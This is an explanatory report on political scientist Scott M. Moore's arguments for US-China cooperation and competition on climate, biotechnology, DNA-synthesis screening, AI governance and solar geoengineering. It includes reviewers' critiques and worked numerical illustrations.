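# Scott M. Moore on US-China Cooperation Against Shared Global Risks

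## What does Scott M. Moore argue about rivalry and shared risks?

Scott M. Moore is a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who writes about China, climate change and new technologies. He focuses on dangers that the United States and China, though rivals, cannot control without each other, such as a warming climate, new pandemics and badly governed artificial intelligence (AI). Moore thinks Washington misjudges which of these dangers call for cooperation. He argues that rivalry can do some good on clean energy, but that the two countries need far more joint work on AI and biotechnology than they attempt.

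Moore came to these views partly through government work. He earned a doctorate in politics at Oxford in 2013 and, according to his CV, spent 2015 and 2016 on the State Department's China desk, then two years at the World Bank running projects in China and East Asia. The State Department job covered environment, science, technology and health, and included extensive work on the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate accord, according to Just Security's profile page *Scott M. Moore*. He has been at Penn since 2018, directing its China programs and, since 2023, teaching as a practice professor. In 2024 and 2025 he was a senior adviser on China and strategic competition in the Pentagon. Most recently, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, announced in its May newsletter *What will happen when Trump meets Xi?* (2026) that he was joining its China center as a nonresident senior fellow.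 His scholarship is mostly about water, climate and energy. None of the eleven journal articles he selects for his CV is about AI, which is relevant when weighing his claims about it.

### The terms

A *transnational risk*, such as overfishing or a new strain of influenza, is a danger that crosses borders, so no country can fully protect itself by acting alone. A *global catastrophic risk*, such as an engineered pandemic, is a danger that could severely harm people across much of the world, and most transnational risks are far less severe.

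A *spillover* is a benefit or harm that one country's action causes to others. A *global public good* benefits all countries, whether or not they paid for it. Moore's standard example, in the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Climate Action in the Age of Great Power Rivalry*, is a stable climate, which nobody can withhold from any country. He makes the textbook argument that because no authority stands above states, each has reason to free-ride, or enjoy the good while leaving others to provide it, so the world ends up with too little of it. Information can also be a global public good. Asian Review of Books' *China's Next Act*, a review of Moore's main book, gives the example of China's release in January 2020 of the genome of the virus behind COVID-19, which made people everywhere safer, including those whose governments had contributed nothing.

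### The argument of *China's Next Act*

Moore made his case at length in *China's Next Act* (Oxford University Press, 2022). He begins by claiming that China is indispensable in two areas, sustainability and emerging technology. He includes climate, ecology and public health in sustainability. *Emerging technology* is technology that is still developing fast and whose uses and dangers remain unsettled, here mainly AI and biotechnology.

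The claim is easy to support for climate. In the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's 2023 podcast *China Plays Competitor, and Collaborator, in the Energy Transition*, Moore put China's share of all the carbon dioxide emitted this century at about 25%. China also produces much of the world's steel and cement, which are hard to make cleanly, and is the largest maker of wind and solar equipment. Moore gives fewer figures for technology, but argues that China is a large player in almost every emerging field, so rules that leave it out would leave out much of the activity they are meant to govern. Dependence runs in both directions. The Asian Review of Books cites the book's findings that the Xinjiang region supplied half the world's polysilicon, a vital material for solar panels, while most AI models ran on software frameworks that Google and Facebook had created.

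Moore concludes from this that "all countries need China to succeed, and vice versa." In ChinaFile's *China's Next Act*, an interview about the book, he described success as a China that meets its targets for cutting carbon, moves away from a polluting and resource-hungry economy, and helps other countries write the rules for AI and biotechnology. He also made an economic case in *Can China Escape the Innovation Trap?* (Moore, 2022), arguing that a China that struggles to innovate will also struggle to grow, and that weak Chinese growth would make it harder for every major economy to recover from that year's slump. He thought Xi Jinping had chosen political control over economic creativity, and he did not see this as good news for foreign governments.

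According to Moore, people in Washington usually treat climate change as a matter for cooperation with China and technology as a matter for competition. During the Paris negotiations, he and his State Department colleagues called climate the "bright spot" in relations with China. Many in the Obama administration wanted emissions cuts, but they also hoped that joint work on climate and disease might draw China into the international system and steady the whole relationship.

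By 2022 Moore judged that this hope had failed, at least for the time being, and he has said he wrote the book partly to understand why. One reason is that the United States tried and failed to keep climate separate from its disputes with China. In August 2022 Beijing suspended climate talks because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. Another reason is a difference in values. Moore told the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy that Western and Chinese leaders both want the jobs and industries that clean technology brings, but that their other motives differ. Chinese leaders worry that pollution could cause unrest. They have in mind Taiwan, where Moore recalled that environmental protests made up 40 to 50% of all protests before military government ended in the late 1980s. So the Party acts on pollution but tightly restricts independent environmental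 groups, which makes it hard for Western governments to build a common programme with China.

Moore told ChinaFile that it is "approximately backwards" to see climate as all about cooperation and technology as all about competition. Slowing climate change now depends largely on building and installing clean technology at much greater scale, and economic rivalry can push governments to pay for that. He thinks emerging technology, which is nearly always discussed in terms of competition, could use far more cooperation, because the risks of AI and biotechnology will stay unmanaged if one of the main developers stands outside the rules.

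Moore defined cooperation and competition in the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *China's Next Act* (2022), a conversation with the climate-policy researcher Angel Hsu. Two countries cooperate when they deal with each other believing that the exchange is good in itself and that both will gain about equally. They compete when they still talk and trade, but each aims to gain more than the other. Competing in this sense doesn't require cutting ties, so a government can compete with China and still buy its solar panels.

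The word "approximately" also matters, because Moore has never said that rivalry will fix the climate. He told Hsu in the same conversation that the world will eventually need a binding agreement that enforces large emissions cuts and punishes any country that breaks it. He had suggested the competitive half of the thesis since at least 2021, when he wrote in a ChinaFile forum that, given the politics, climate diplomacy would have to rest more on competition than on cooperation. He hoped for a "virtuous" contest in clean energy and in climate finance for poor countries. In the abstract of his 2023 article *Sino-American competition and the future of climate cooperation*, he called for more rigorous assessment of whether competition might help or harm climate action, which means he regards this half of the thesis as still to be tested.

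According to the summary of *China's Next Act* on Moore's website, "only cooperation can lower the risks" of AI and other disruptive technologies. In the interviews, he talks more mildly about giving cooperation more attention. The milder version is easier to defend, since a country can clearly lower some AI risks by regulating its own companies.

### A two-country illustration

An example, not Moore's own, shows why two rivals might need an agreement for one task but not for another. Suppose a clean-technology investment costs a country 10 and returns 12 to that country and 4 to its rival, which gets cheaper equipment and cleaner air. Suppose also that a safety precaution, such as a strict rule for risky laboratory work, costs a country 10 and returns 6 to each country, because an accident in either would hurt both.

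| | Both act | Only A acts | Neither acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-technology investment | A +6, B +6 | A +2, B +4 | A 0, B 0 |
| Safety precaution | A +2, B +2 | A −4, B +6 | A 0, B 0 |

Each country makes the investment unprompted because it has a net gain of 2 whatever the other does. Neither takes the precaution alone, because it would give up 10 for a benefit of 6, a net loss of 4. If both took it, each would receive 12 for its 10, a net gain of 2, but neither will do so without a deal.

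The example also shows where "backwards" is too simple. The two rows differ in how much of the benefit stays with the country that pays, which has little to do with whether the field is climate or technology. Closing a coal plant early belongs with the precaution because the cost falls at home and most of the benefit goes abroad. Developing a profitable AI model belongs with the investment, and no treaty is needed to encourage it. So Moore's reversal holds if one compares clean-technology *investment* with technology *safety*, but not if one compares the two fields as wholes. His continued demand for a binding climate agreement suggests that he knows this.

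Cheating is the first of several practical problems missing from the numbers. Once both countries have promised the precaution, either can do better by secretly dropping it, getting 6 instead of 2 and leaving the other with −4. A penalty above 4 would remove the temptation if every breach were detected. If inspectors caught only half of them, the penalty would have to exceed 8. This is why Moore wants a climate agreement with penalties, and smokestacks are much easier to monitor than laboratories or data centers.

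Relative power is harder to deal with. In the table a country cares only about its own total, whereas competition by Moore's definition means trying to gain more than the other side. Say that a government counts each unit its rival gains as a loss of *w* units to itself. Investing is then worth 2 − 4*w* to it, which turns negative once *w* passes one half. The joint precaution is worth 2 − 2*w*, which stays positive until *w* reaches 1. With these numbers, jealousy of the rival would stop the clean-technology investment before it spoiled the appeal of the safety deal, which is hardly what Moore's thesis would lead one to expect. (The result depends on the size of the spillover. If the rival gained 2 from the investment instead of 4, the two thresholds would coincide.)

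Besides helpful spillovers, Moore's case therefore needs rivalry to make governments want to spend money they would otherwise have kept. He claims that it does, and usually cites the Inflation Reduction Act, the American clean-energy law of 2022, which President Biden justified partly as a way to compete with China. In the terms of the example, no government would fund a project that costs 10 and returns only 9 at home. But a government that also valued keeping up with its rival at 2 would fund it, and the rest of the world would get the spillover.

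The example also treats each country as a single decision-maker with known payoffs, but firms, ministries and provinces decide separately, and nobody knows how much harm an AI accident would do.

### What reviewers accept and dispute

Reviewers have mostly liked the book's approach of looking at China through shared problems as well as trade and military power. The Asian Review of Books raised no substantial objection. Its reviewer found a strong case that separating the two economies would carry enormous costs, and considered Moore's selective approach workable. Moore would encourage trade, investment and joint research in general, keep a handful of "keystone" technologies under domestic control, and help to write international standards before others do. To show what happens when others write them first, the reviewer cites the 5G mobile standard of 2018, when the International Telecommunication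 Union, then under Chinese leadership, chose specifications that benefited the Chinese company Huawei. The review ends with the precedent of the polio vaccine trials on which the United States and the Soviet Union worked together in the 1950s. The precedent is encouraging, though rivals give up much less by working together on a vaccine trial than by accepting limits on a technology their armies may want.

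Specialists in Chinese politics have more to complain about. Moore usually writes of China as if it were one actor, and he says little about the agencies, state-owned companies and local governments that pull its policy in different directions. This is odd, because in principle he holds the opposite view. On his website he describes today's China as looking "more like a network than a nation-state," and in the ChinaFile interview he complained that American debate lumps Chinese technology firms together with the Party when their interests differ. He thinks that difference gives foreigners an opening, though he grants that the Party has the decisive advantage. The criticism that he didn't carry this idea far enough has some force, because the value of a promise from Beijing to restrain a technology depends on how much control it has over the people who build it.

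His interviewer at ChinaFile, Susan Jakes, asked how the two countries could cooperate on technologies so bound up with political values when their political systems have such different goals. Moore replied that companies, universities and local governments might cooperate, as well as national governments. His reply doesn't really address the difference in values. That matters because he blames a clash of values for the poor record of climate cooperation, and one would expect the same clash over AI, which governments can use for surveillance and censorship.

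Baiq Wardhani, a professor of international relations at Universitas Airlangga in Indonesia, challenges the thesis most directly. In her *Book Review* (2025), she calls the core argument persuasive but asks whether Moore overrates sustainability and plays down China's hard-power ambitions. She points to China's rapid military modernisation, its assertiveness in the South China Sea and its threats towards Taiwan, and finds his framework "occasionally too tidy." Her account of the book needs some caution, because the chapter titles she lists do not match the published contents and she discusses at length a case study of the Pacific Islands that the other reviewers do not mention. Her criticisms of that case study are best set aside, but her question about hard power is unaffected because it concerns the thesis rather than the details of any chapter.

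Moore had in effect answered it three years earlier. He told ChinaFile that trade, geopolitical rivalry and military competition are all important, but that sustainability and technology will shape how any crisis over Taiwan unfolds, so both hawks and doves have reason to study them. This is plausible for technology, but the clearest episode so far suggests the opposite for climate. In August 2022 a quarrel over Taiwan stopped the climate talks, and climate issues had no visible effect on the quarrel. Moore's later writing moves somewhat closer to Wardhani's view. In his digest for the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy, the first danger he lists is that a conflict over Taiwan or another flashpoint could halt climate cooperation again, and for longer.

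## What cooperation does Moore want on pandemics, biotechnology and AI?

Moore has written far more about biotechnology than about AI, and his proposals for it are more detailed. Just Security's profile lists China's biotechnology sector as his main interest among emerging technologies, ahead of quantum systems and robotics. He set out his views at greatest length in *China's Role in the Global Biotechnology Sector and Implications for U.S. Policy* (2020), a Brookings brief written during the first months of COVID-19. He wanted the US to stay ahead of China by spending more on its own biotechnology, and to open official talks with the Chinese government about the dangers.

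### Staying ahead

Moore described a Chinese biotechnology industry that had received a great deal of money but had so far produced rather little. By some estimates, Chinese governments at all levels had put more than $100 billion into the life sciences, and private investors added about $45 billion between 2015 and 2017. But all of China's drug companies combined spent about $7.5 billion on research in 2017, while the Swiss company Roche alone spent $11 billion the next year. China produced nearly half the world's patent applications in industrial biotechnology from 2012 to 2014 but made only 112 applications abroad, which suggested few breakthroughs. The main exception was CAR-T, a cancer treatment in which doctors modify a patient's own immune cells. China had matched or passed the United States in CAR-T because of cheap manufacturing and light regulation.

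He concluded that the United States would probably keep its lead, and that the biggest threat to it came from American policy. Public funding for biotechnology research had fallen from $33.6 billion in 2010 to $27.7 billion in 2015, and foreign scientists were finding it harder to come to the country. So he asked for more public funding, easier visas for researchers and students, more flexible rules for treatments like CAR-T, and stricter security for Americans' medical data, all measures Washington could take without Beijing's agreement.

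Moore expected significant Chinese innovations "in the decades ahead," but some arrived within about five years. In testimony to a congressional commission on China, Groenewegen Lau (2025) described steady progress towards more innovative Chinese drugs, including a few that were the first of their kind. China now starts about as many clinical trials of new drugs as the United States, according to the Washington Examiner's *The fastest way to lose the biotech race with China* (2026). That is an opinion article against drug-price legislation, so its author has a motive to make the Chinese challenge look large, and trials measure effort better than success. China's progress makes it harder to write safety rules without China, and Washington would no longer be negotiating from the comfortable lead Moore described.

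### Pandemics and gene editing

Moore's brief proposed joint work in two areas, vaccines and the regulation of synthetic biology, which involves designing and building new genes and organisms. On vaccines, he suggested that the two countries could work together to trace COVID-19 cases and to develop and distribute vaccines in poorer countries, though he admitted it was unclear whether Beijing was open to this. They instead supplied rival vaccines and quarrelled about where the virus came from.

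For synthetic biology, he proposed starting with existing *Track 2 dialogue*, talks between scholars, former officials or companies that do not bind their governments. Officials would then take over with a regular high-level dialogue on biosafety (preventing laboratory accidents) and biosecurity (preventing theft and deliberate misuse). Its main job would be to secure dangerous microbes and the DNA templates from which somebody might build a virus. He had made much of this case in a 2019 Foreign Policy article, *China's Biotech Boom Could Transform Lives – or Destroy Them*. He cites it in the brief for the need to keep DNA templates away from dangerous people and for a comparison with nuclear security.

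The nuclear comparison is only partly right. Washington and Beijing both lose if terrorists get a nuclear bomb or a weaponized virus, and they can recognize that even if they dislike each other. But bomb material is scarce, and inspectors can count it. Moore stresses that CRISPR, the leading gene-editing tool, is cheap and increasingly easy to use. Under an agreement on biology, inspectors would have far more laboratories to watch and no stockpile to count.

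Six months later, Moore made a smaller request with Mahlet Mesfin, a former White House science adviser. Their article in The Hill, *Why the Nobel Prize shows the US and China need to work...* (2020), appeared just after Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier won the Nobel Prize for CRISPR. Because relations had become so tense, it recommended beginning with Track 2 dialogue, in which scientists would discuss three topics: common standards for research on human subjects, how to apply the US National Academy of Sciences' guidance on editing human genomes, and a shared approach to medical data that protects patients without slowing the response to an epidemic. Moore and Mesfin did not ask either government to accept a limit.

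Their main example was He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who announced in 2018 that he had edited human embryos to protect them from HIV. His case shows that one researcher can ignore an international norm. It is a weaker example of a transnational risk, because the medical danger fell on the children he created and not on people abroad. An engineered virus could endanger people in other countries, so Moore's case for involving China is much stronger there.

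In the third article of 2020, published in the Washington Post in May, Emanuel and Moore asked why COVID-19 and other diseases had started in China. Moore's own summary is that economics and geography were "equally important" causes alongside the authoritarian system, which foreign commentators blamed. This is a more modest claim than the headline, *Economics, not politics, helps explain why coronavirus and other diseases started in China*. If Emanuel and Moore are right, new diseases would still emerge in a freer China, and other countries would need early warning from it under any government. This doesn't excuse secrecy, because politics can determine how soon the rest of the world hears of an outbreak even when it has little to do with causing it.

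Chinese law is one obstacle to that kind of warning. Moore reported in the brief that Beijing declared biomedical data a "national strategic resource" in 2016 and used its export rules in 2018 to shut down several research projects, including one between Peking University and Oxford. Scientists who cannot send patient data abroad in normal times will probably not find it easier during an epidemic.

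### Should the United States cut its ties with Chinese biotechnology?

By 2022 some members of Congress wanted to blacklist Chinese biotechnology companies. Moore and the sociologist Abigail Coplin opposed them in ChinaFile's *Closing the US to Chinese Biotech Would Do Far More Harm Than Good* (2022). They argued that making advanced chips takes very expensive equipment and rare skills, while biotechnology is cheap to enter and much of its basic science is public, so discoveries spread quickly and seldom keep one country ahead for long. In their view, blocking Chinese companies would hardly slow China down, but American firms would lose access to Chinese scientists, drugs and clinical trials.

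They cite Wang Nianshuang, a Tsinghua University graduate whose research at the University of Texas helped to stabilise the coronavirus spike protein used in the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines. His work is a good reason to let Chinese scientists into American laboratories, but it is little evidence on whether American hospitals should buy from Chinese companies. Their point about trade is more relevant. Chinese, American and European firms regularly license each other's drugs, and Chinese trials, which recruit patients quickly and cheaply, help American regulators decide what to approve.

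They also thought Washington was worrying about the wrong things. They called talk of genetically enhanced Chinese soldiers "wildly exaggerated." The genomics company BGI had collected data from millions of prenatal tests, but that appeared to be legal and similar to what its foreign competitors do. They were more troubled by Beijing's refusal to share data in return and by its use of DNA databases against the Uyghurs and others. They supported a ban on exporting biomedical equipment to the organisations involved in using the databases this way.

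Coplin and Moore made three requests of Washington:

- a coherent biotechnology policy, with more research funding, training and immigration, and an end to programmes like the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against theft of research that many people saw as xenophobic
- common standards for American medical data, and pressure on Beijing to share its own
- a bigger role for scientists and industry in making policy

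Elsewhere in the article they say that the two countries need to begin agreeing on rules for gene editing and synthetic biology. The three requests are mainly advice on competing well, and none of them would begin that process.

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a bipartisan body created by Congress, made the opposing case in 2025. It called for at least $15 billion in new federal spending over five years and wanted to stop companies that work with American security agencies from using Chinese suppliers that pose a threat. It warned that if policymakers did not secure America's position within three years, they would "risk ceding profound military, geopolitical, and economic advantages to China," as quoted in the Washington Examiner. In December 2025 Congress passed a version of the Biosecure Act, which restricts federal purchases from biotechnology companies that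 the government considers a security concern and mainly targets Chinese firms. Lee (2026), in *The next tech war*, reported new American calls for tighter controls as Chinese firms moved into more valuable products.

The commission and Moore largely agree on money and talent but disagree about dependence on China. Moore and Coplin treat biotechnology as a flow of ideas, and they are persuasive about ideas, because no country can keep a published discovery to itself. The commission is also concerned with suppliers, and manufacturing capacity spreads more slowly than published research. Moore himself noted fears in 2020 that China's hold on drug ingredients might let Beijing cut off American patients in a conflict, but the 2022 article doesn't really address this problem.

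Cutting ties would also do some harm. The Wire China reported in August 2024 that shares in two companies of the WuXi group, which does research and manufacturing for Western drugmakers, had fallen by about 45% and 65% since January as Congress considered restrictions. Many American customers were already talking to other manufacturers. Moore predicted that the break-up of WuXi's cross-border business would have effects for the foreseeable future, like the upheaval in the chip industry.

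Moore's arguments apply more to a general closing of the market than to a narrow rule about federal contracts. He would keep some "keystone" technologies at home. If there is good evidence that a particular supplier has become both indispensable and unreliable, he should move closer to the commission's position, at least on that supplier.

Some would cooperate with allies instead of China. Rostoum (2026), in *Allies in Innovation*, argues that the United States and Europe can prevent Chinese dominance by pooling talent, capital and research. That may help them compete, but it does nothing about an accident or a careless supplier in China, and Moore thinks those risks can't be addressed without China.

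China's good faith is also in question. Moore and Coplin describe its 2020 laws on biosafety and biosecurity as among the world's strictest, "on paper at least." Araz, in *China Adopts Biotechnology Regulation, Amid Authoritarianism Concerns*, doubts Beijing's sincerity because of its poor record on bioethics. He expects it to promote standards that suit itself and wants to limit its influence on new norms. His doubt is reasonable, though limiting China's influence makes sense only for some norms. Democracies can write rules on genetic surveillance without China, but a rule on engineered viruses would be much weaker if it didn't cover China's laboratories.

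### Screening orders for DNA

Moore wants to keep gene templates from dangerous people, and some companies that sell DNA to researchers already screen their orders. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, promise to check each customer and compare the ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. The members include BGI and GenScript, two of the largest suppliers, which have major operations in China. In 2024 the White House told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that policy.

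American rules of this kind cover American buyers. A buyer elsewhere can look for the least careful supplier in the world, so China matters a great deal. It is less clear how much the two countries need to do together. Suppose, for illustration, that there are ten suppliers, five in each country, and each one that screens catches a dangerous order nine times in ten. A determined buyer tries them one after another. If a group of suppliers shares refusals, the first refusal warns the whole group, and they all turn the buyer away.

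| Arrangement | Chance that the buyer succeeds |
|---|---|
| One supplier does not screen at all | 100% |
| All ten screen, and none shares refusals | 65% |
| Suppliers share refusals in one country only | 47% |
| Suppliers share refusals within each country, but not across the border | 19% |
| All ten share refusals | 10% |

The first row supports Moore's claim that nobody can manage the risk without China, assuming that the buyer can find the careless supplier. Yet the chance falls most, from 65% to 19%, when each country organises its own suppliers, which requires similar rules in both countries but hardly any trust between them. Sharing warnings across the border then cuts the chance from 19% to 10%. That is worthwhile, but it would mean giving customers' names to a rival.

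In practice, screening probably stops a clever buyer less than nine times in ten. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that they had disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus and ordered them from 38 suppliers, of which 36 sent the DNA. So the United States has much to fix whatever Beijing does. Screening also takes suppliers time and money, and a government may hesitate to require it while foreign competitors don't have to do it. An understanding with China would remove this excuse, and it would be fairly easy to reach, since neither side has to reveal anything about its weapons or its best research.

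### What Moore says about AI

Moore's position on AI is brief. In the 2022 interview with ChinaFile, he said that the world cannot address AI's risks without China, which he hopes will help "set the rules of the road." He named possible participants but no measures. Perry World House's *Book Talk* (2022), a notice from his university, also lists AI among several shared challenges on which America should balance competition with cooperation. The book summary with the stronger "only cooperation" line may not be in his words, since Capital Spectator (2022) reprinted it and credited it to the publisher.

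His specific proposals on AI are domestic. In a 2019 Wall Street Journal article with Ezekiel Emanuel and Amy Gadsden, he called for big federal investments in AI, gene editing and quantum computing. In the Brookings brief, he suggested fellowships to bring specialists in AI and biomedicine together. Both proposals would help America compete. His CV, Moore (2026), lists no opinion articles with titles about AI risk, though he is planning a book, *Leapfrog*, about China's long effort to become a technology superpower.

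Moore gives a reason to negotiate with China about AI, but he does not say which AI systems an agreement should cover, what it should forbid, or how either country would know that the other was complying. A reader could apply his plan for biotechnology, in which scholars talk first, then officials, and common standards come last, but Moore does not propose this himself.

Domestic regulation can lower some AI risks, but no government can deal alone with a foreign model that helps people make a weapon, or with two armies that each rush an unreliable system into service because the other might. Moore is right that China has to be involved in addressing dangers like these, so it matters a good deal what the two countries can safely do together.

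The best answer comes from other researchers, Bucknall, Siddiqui, Thurnherr and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (One coauthor is Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, who is easy to confuse with Moore.) They start from an objection a security official would make, that joint work on safety may also make AI more powerful, reveal secrets or give a rival the opportunity to do harm. These dangers vary by subject, so they compared several areas of research instead of asking whether cooperation is good in general.

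Verification and shared protocols came out as promising areas. Verification methods let one side check the other's claims about its AI, such as how much computing power it used to train a model, ideally without seeing the model itself. Shared protocols are common procedures for tasks such as testing a system or reporting an accident. Neither requires a company to hand over its best model. Tests for dangerous abilities are harder to share, because a good test of whether a model can help build a pathogen may contain much of the information needed to build one.

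This supports the milder version of Moore's view, that AI could use more cooperation than it gets, and adds some specifics he leaves out. Verification is the more valuable of the two, since rivals are unwilling to sign a rule on AI if they fear the other side could secretly break it. But Bucknall and colleagues are writing about research. Even if American and Chinese scientists worked out together how to count the chips in a data center, their governments would still have to decide whether to let the other side's inspectors in.

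## Where does Moore think rivalry helps on climate, and where does it need rules?

Moore expects rivalry to help on climate wherever the main job is to build more of something, such as solar panels, wind turbines or batteries. A government may pay for these to win export markets or to stop depending on an enemy's fuel, and the climate benefits whatever the motive. But Moore wants a treaty on technology that cools the planet directly, because the danger there is that some government will do too much of it.

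### Rivalry as a source of money

The idea grew out of a February 2020 Foreign Affairs essay, also carried by Brookings, in which Moore, Tarun Chhabra and Dominic Tierney told the American left that foreign rivals had often led Congress to spend more. The federal budget rose from $6.8 billion in 1938 to $98.3 billion in 1945, and fear of the Soviet Union later helped secure funding for highways, schools and science. Their recent example was the BUILD Act of 2018. Republicans who had resisted new aid agencies backed one that could spend up to $60 billion because they worried about China's lending abroad. Moore and his co-authors wanted to use the same motive to double or triple federal research spending.

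According to the summary on Moore's website, competition with China "can help fight climate change." Moore barely argues this in the essay. He mentions climate change once, among the concerns on which Washington must secure Beijing's cooperation.

Moore made the climate case in full in his 2024 digest for the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy, and his best evidence comes from Europe. Russia supplied about 40% of Europe's imported gas before it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and by his account direct imports then fell almost to zero. The European Union raised its renewable energy target to 42.5% by 2030 and committed €210 billion. Installed solar capacity grew by nearly half in a year. Researchers he cites think the crisis may have brought Europe's energy transition forward by as much as a decade, although Germany also burned more coal for a while.

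Europe's experience is a poor guide to rivalry with China, though. Russia sold Europe fossil fuel, so Europe could buy less from Russia and cut emissions at the same time. China sells solar panels and batteries, so a government that wants to buy less from China has to find them elsewhere, usually at a higher price, or do without.

The Inflation Reduction Act is a closer comparison. The EU responded with its own industrial plan, and Moore saw the possible start of a "virtuous cycle" of investment. But in July 2025, although rivalry with China had hardly eased, a Congress that preferred oil and gas ended or phased out most of the law's tax credits for wind, solar and electric cars. Fear of China may help pass a clean-energy law, but it wasn't enough to preserve these credits.

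China's build-up of clean industry is better evidence for Moore. In the 2010s, with some encouragement from foreign advisers and campaign groups, Beijing came to believe that investing early in renewables and electric vehicles would bring lasting commercial advantages. Cheap loans and state support then helped Chinese firms displace foreign ones in most of the market. Coal still supplied about 60% of China's electricity in 2023, though its share has fallen since. Competition for new industries gives a government good reason to build solar factories, but much less reason to close coal plants.

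Moore and Erin Sikorsky, a specialist in climate security, added prestige to the list of motives in a 2023 Foreign Policy article, *The U.S. Can Steal China's Climate Leadership Crown*. They thought China's climate leadership was slipping and urged the United States to step in. Two years later, the United States was leaving the Paris Agreement again. Moore's 2025 research project, described in the Wilson Center's *Scott Moore*, assumed that national cooperation was unlikely in the near term. It looked instead to next-generation energy technologies and border carbon adjustments, charges on imports based on the carbon emitted in making them.

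His European and American cases are a start on the assessment he called for in *Sino-American competition and the future of climate cooperation*, but he picked episodes where policy became stronger. A fair test would also include cases where rivalry grew but clean-energy spending did not.

### Adaptation in poorer countries

Moore also asks whether rivalry might pay for adaptation, meaning flood defences, hardier crops and other ways of living with a hotter climate. A rich country has good reason to protect itself even without a rival. China, perhaps the most exposed of the major economies, has had success with flood control and aims to be a "climate-resilient society" by 2035. Many poorer countries cannot afford to do the same. Moore and Freymann (2023), in *China Doesn't Want A Geoengineering Disaster*, cite United Nations estimates that adaptation could cost developing countries $500 billion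 a year by 2050 if emissions stay high.

Rivalry would have to help these countries through foreign aid. Moore's one example is the international fund for "loss and damage" from climate change. He thinks the United States and the EU agreed to support the fund partly to isolate China diplomatically and press it to contribute. He calls this benefit more speculative than the others, and he is right, because countries can agree to create a fund without paying into it.

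The contest may also hurt poorer countries. A piece in The Diplomat (2025) warned that Southeast Asian countries could be trapped between rival green industrial policies, and proposed financing that would not make borrowers choose a side. Moore made a related argument in a 2023 Foreign Affairs article, urging the World Bank to make global warming its top priority.

### Tariffs and Chinese batteries

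World Politics Review called relying on competition "a risky proposition" that could endanger a timely energy transition. Moore accepts much of this. In the digest he warns that tariffs make clean technology more expensive and slow its spread, and that a trade war between the United States and China could draw in the EU and others. He urges governments to avoid protectionism in clean technology and to design border carbon charges so that they don't provoke such a war. He also fears a "pro-carbon coalition" of Russia and other autocracies selling cheap oil and gas to their friends. He would use sanctions to deter it, though sanctions might equally push those countries closer together.

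Moore's advice on tariffs is sensible but hard to follow, because the politicians who vote for clean-energy subsidies often want protection for local factories in return. Moore admits that protectionist policies may help win support for the spending. Suppose a solar and battery project costs $100 million, including $60 million for Chinese equipment. A 30% subsidy cuts the cost to $70 million. If the government also puts a 50% tariff on the equipment, the project costs $130 million before the subsidy and $91 million after it, so the tariff wipes out most of the saving. With a tariff above about 71%, the developer would be better off with neither policy. This assumes that the developer has no other supplier and pays the whole tariff, though domestic factories might eventually bring the price down again. Moore doesn't estimate how the effects of subsidies and tariffs compare in practice, and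 his claim about rivalry depends on that comparison.

Batteries are the hardest case. Moore and Madeline Craig-Scheckman wrote in The Hill in April 2025 that Chinese firms controlled more than 70% of the world's battery manufacturing capacity. They thought it unwise and unrealistic for America to give up electric vehicles, so the country had to reduce its need for Chinese batteries another way. They proposed recycling, which according to their headline would make the country "far less dependent on China."

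That seems too hopeful, at least for the next decade. Recyclers can recover lithium and other metals from old batteries, but the supply depends on how many batteries people bought years ago. If a battery lasts 12 years and sales grow by 15% a year, the batteries retiring this year equal only 19% of this year's sales. A recycler that recovered nine-tenths of their material could meet about 17% of the current need. Recycling would be a useful hedge if Beijing cut off mineral supplies, but most of the factories that can turn the recovered material into new cells are Chinese.

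The United States could instead let Chinese companies build in America. In a series of discussions, Brookings (2026) asked experts to weigh faster deployment against security risks and dependence on China. They discussed risks in hardware, data storage and electric vehicles, and cases such as Ford's arrangement with the Chinese battery maker CATL. Moore was not a listed speaker, but a podcast he took part in ended with a similar suggestion, that Washington might negotiate deals with Chinese companies to keep American industries competitive. Such deals fit his idea of competition, which leaves room for trade, better than tariffs do. They also need Beijing's consent. China has restricted rare earth exports, and by May 2026 it was considering limits on exports of the machinery that makes solar panels.

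### How solar geoengineering works

*Solar geoengineering*, also called solar radiation modification, means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back to space. Moore has concentrated on one method, stratospheric aerosol injection. Aircraft or balloons would release sulfur dioxide about 20 kilometres up, where it would form tiny droplets that reflect sunlight. The droplets do this directly, though Moore sometimes describes the particles as seeding clouds. Large volcanic eruptions have the same effect. In 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines released about 20 million tons of sulfur dioxide and cooled the world by roughly 0.5°C over the following year.

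Moore's fullest account of the risks of geoengineering is *Geoengineering Wars and Atmospheric Governance* (Martin and Moore, 2025), written with the law professor Craig Martin. It cites a plan that would cost about $2.25 billion a year and lower temperatures by 0.25°C per decade compared with doing nothing. By contrast, making aviation alone carbon neutral by 2050 might cost $5 trillion.

The greenhouse gases would stay in the air, however, and the oceans would keep getting more acidic. Models suggest that a large programme could interrupt monsoons and dry out parts of the Amazon, sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia, and sulfates would probably damage the ozone layer. If the flights stopped while greenhouse gases were still high, the suppressed warming would return quickly, which researchers call *termination shock*. Moore said in the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy podcast *Navigating the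 Geopolitical Risks of Solar Geoengineering* that the technique makes sense only as a way to gain time while countries cut emissions, but he did not think the world should rule it out.

### Could one country act alone?

Economists call this a *free-driver* problem, the reverse of free-riding. Artificial cooling is so cheap, and relieves a hot country so quickly, that one government may go ahead even though much of the harm falls on others. Suppose one country wants no artificial cooling, another wants 0.3°C and a third wants 1°C. If each can act alone, the world gets 1°C, because the other two have no easy way to remove the particles.

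Moore suggests that a small country like the Maldives, or even a company or a wealthy individual, could deploy stratospheric aerosol injection. This is doubtful. The cheap plan would cost about a third of the Maldives' yearly output, and experts disagree about whether existing aircraft could carry it out. The Salata Institute's *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection* (2025) presents Horton, Smith and Keith's conclusion that only the United States and China could do it at scale over the objections of other countries. Smith also helped produce the cost estimate that Martin and Moore use.

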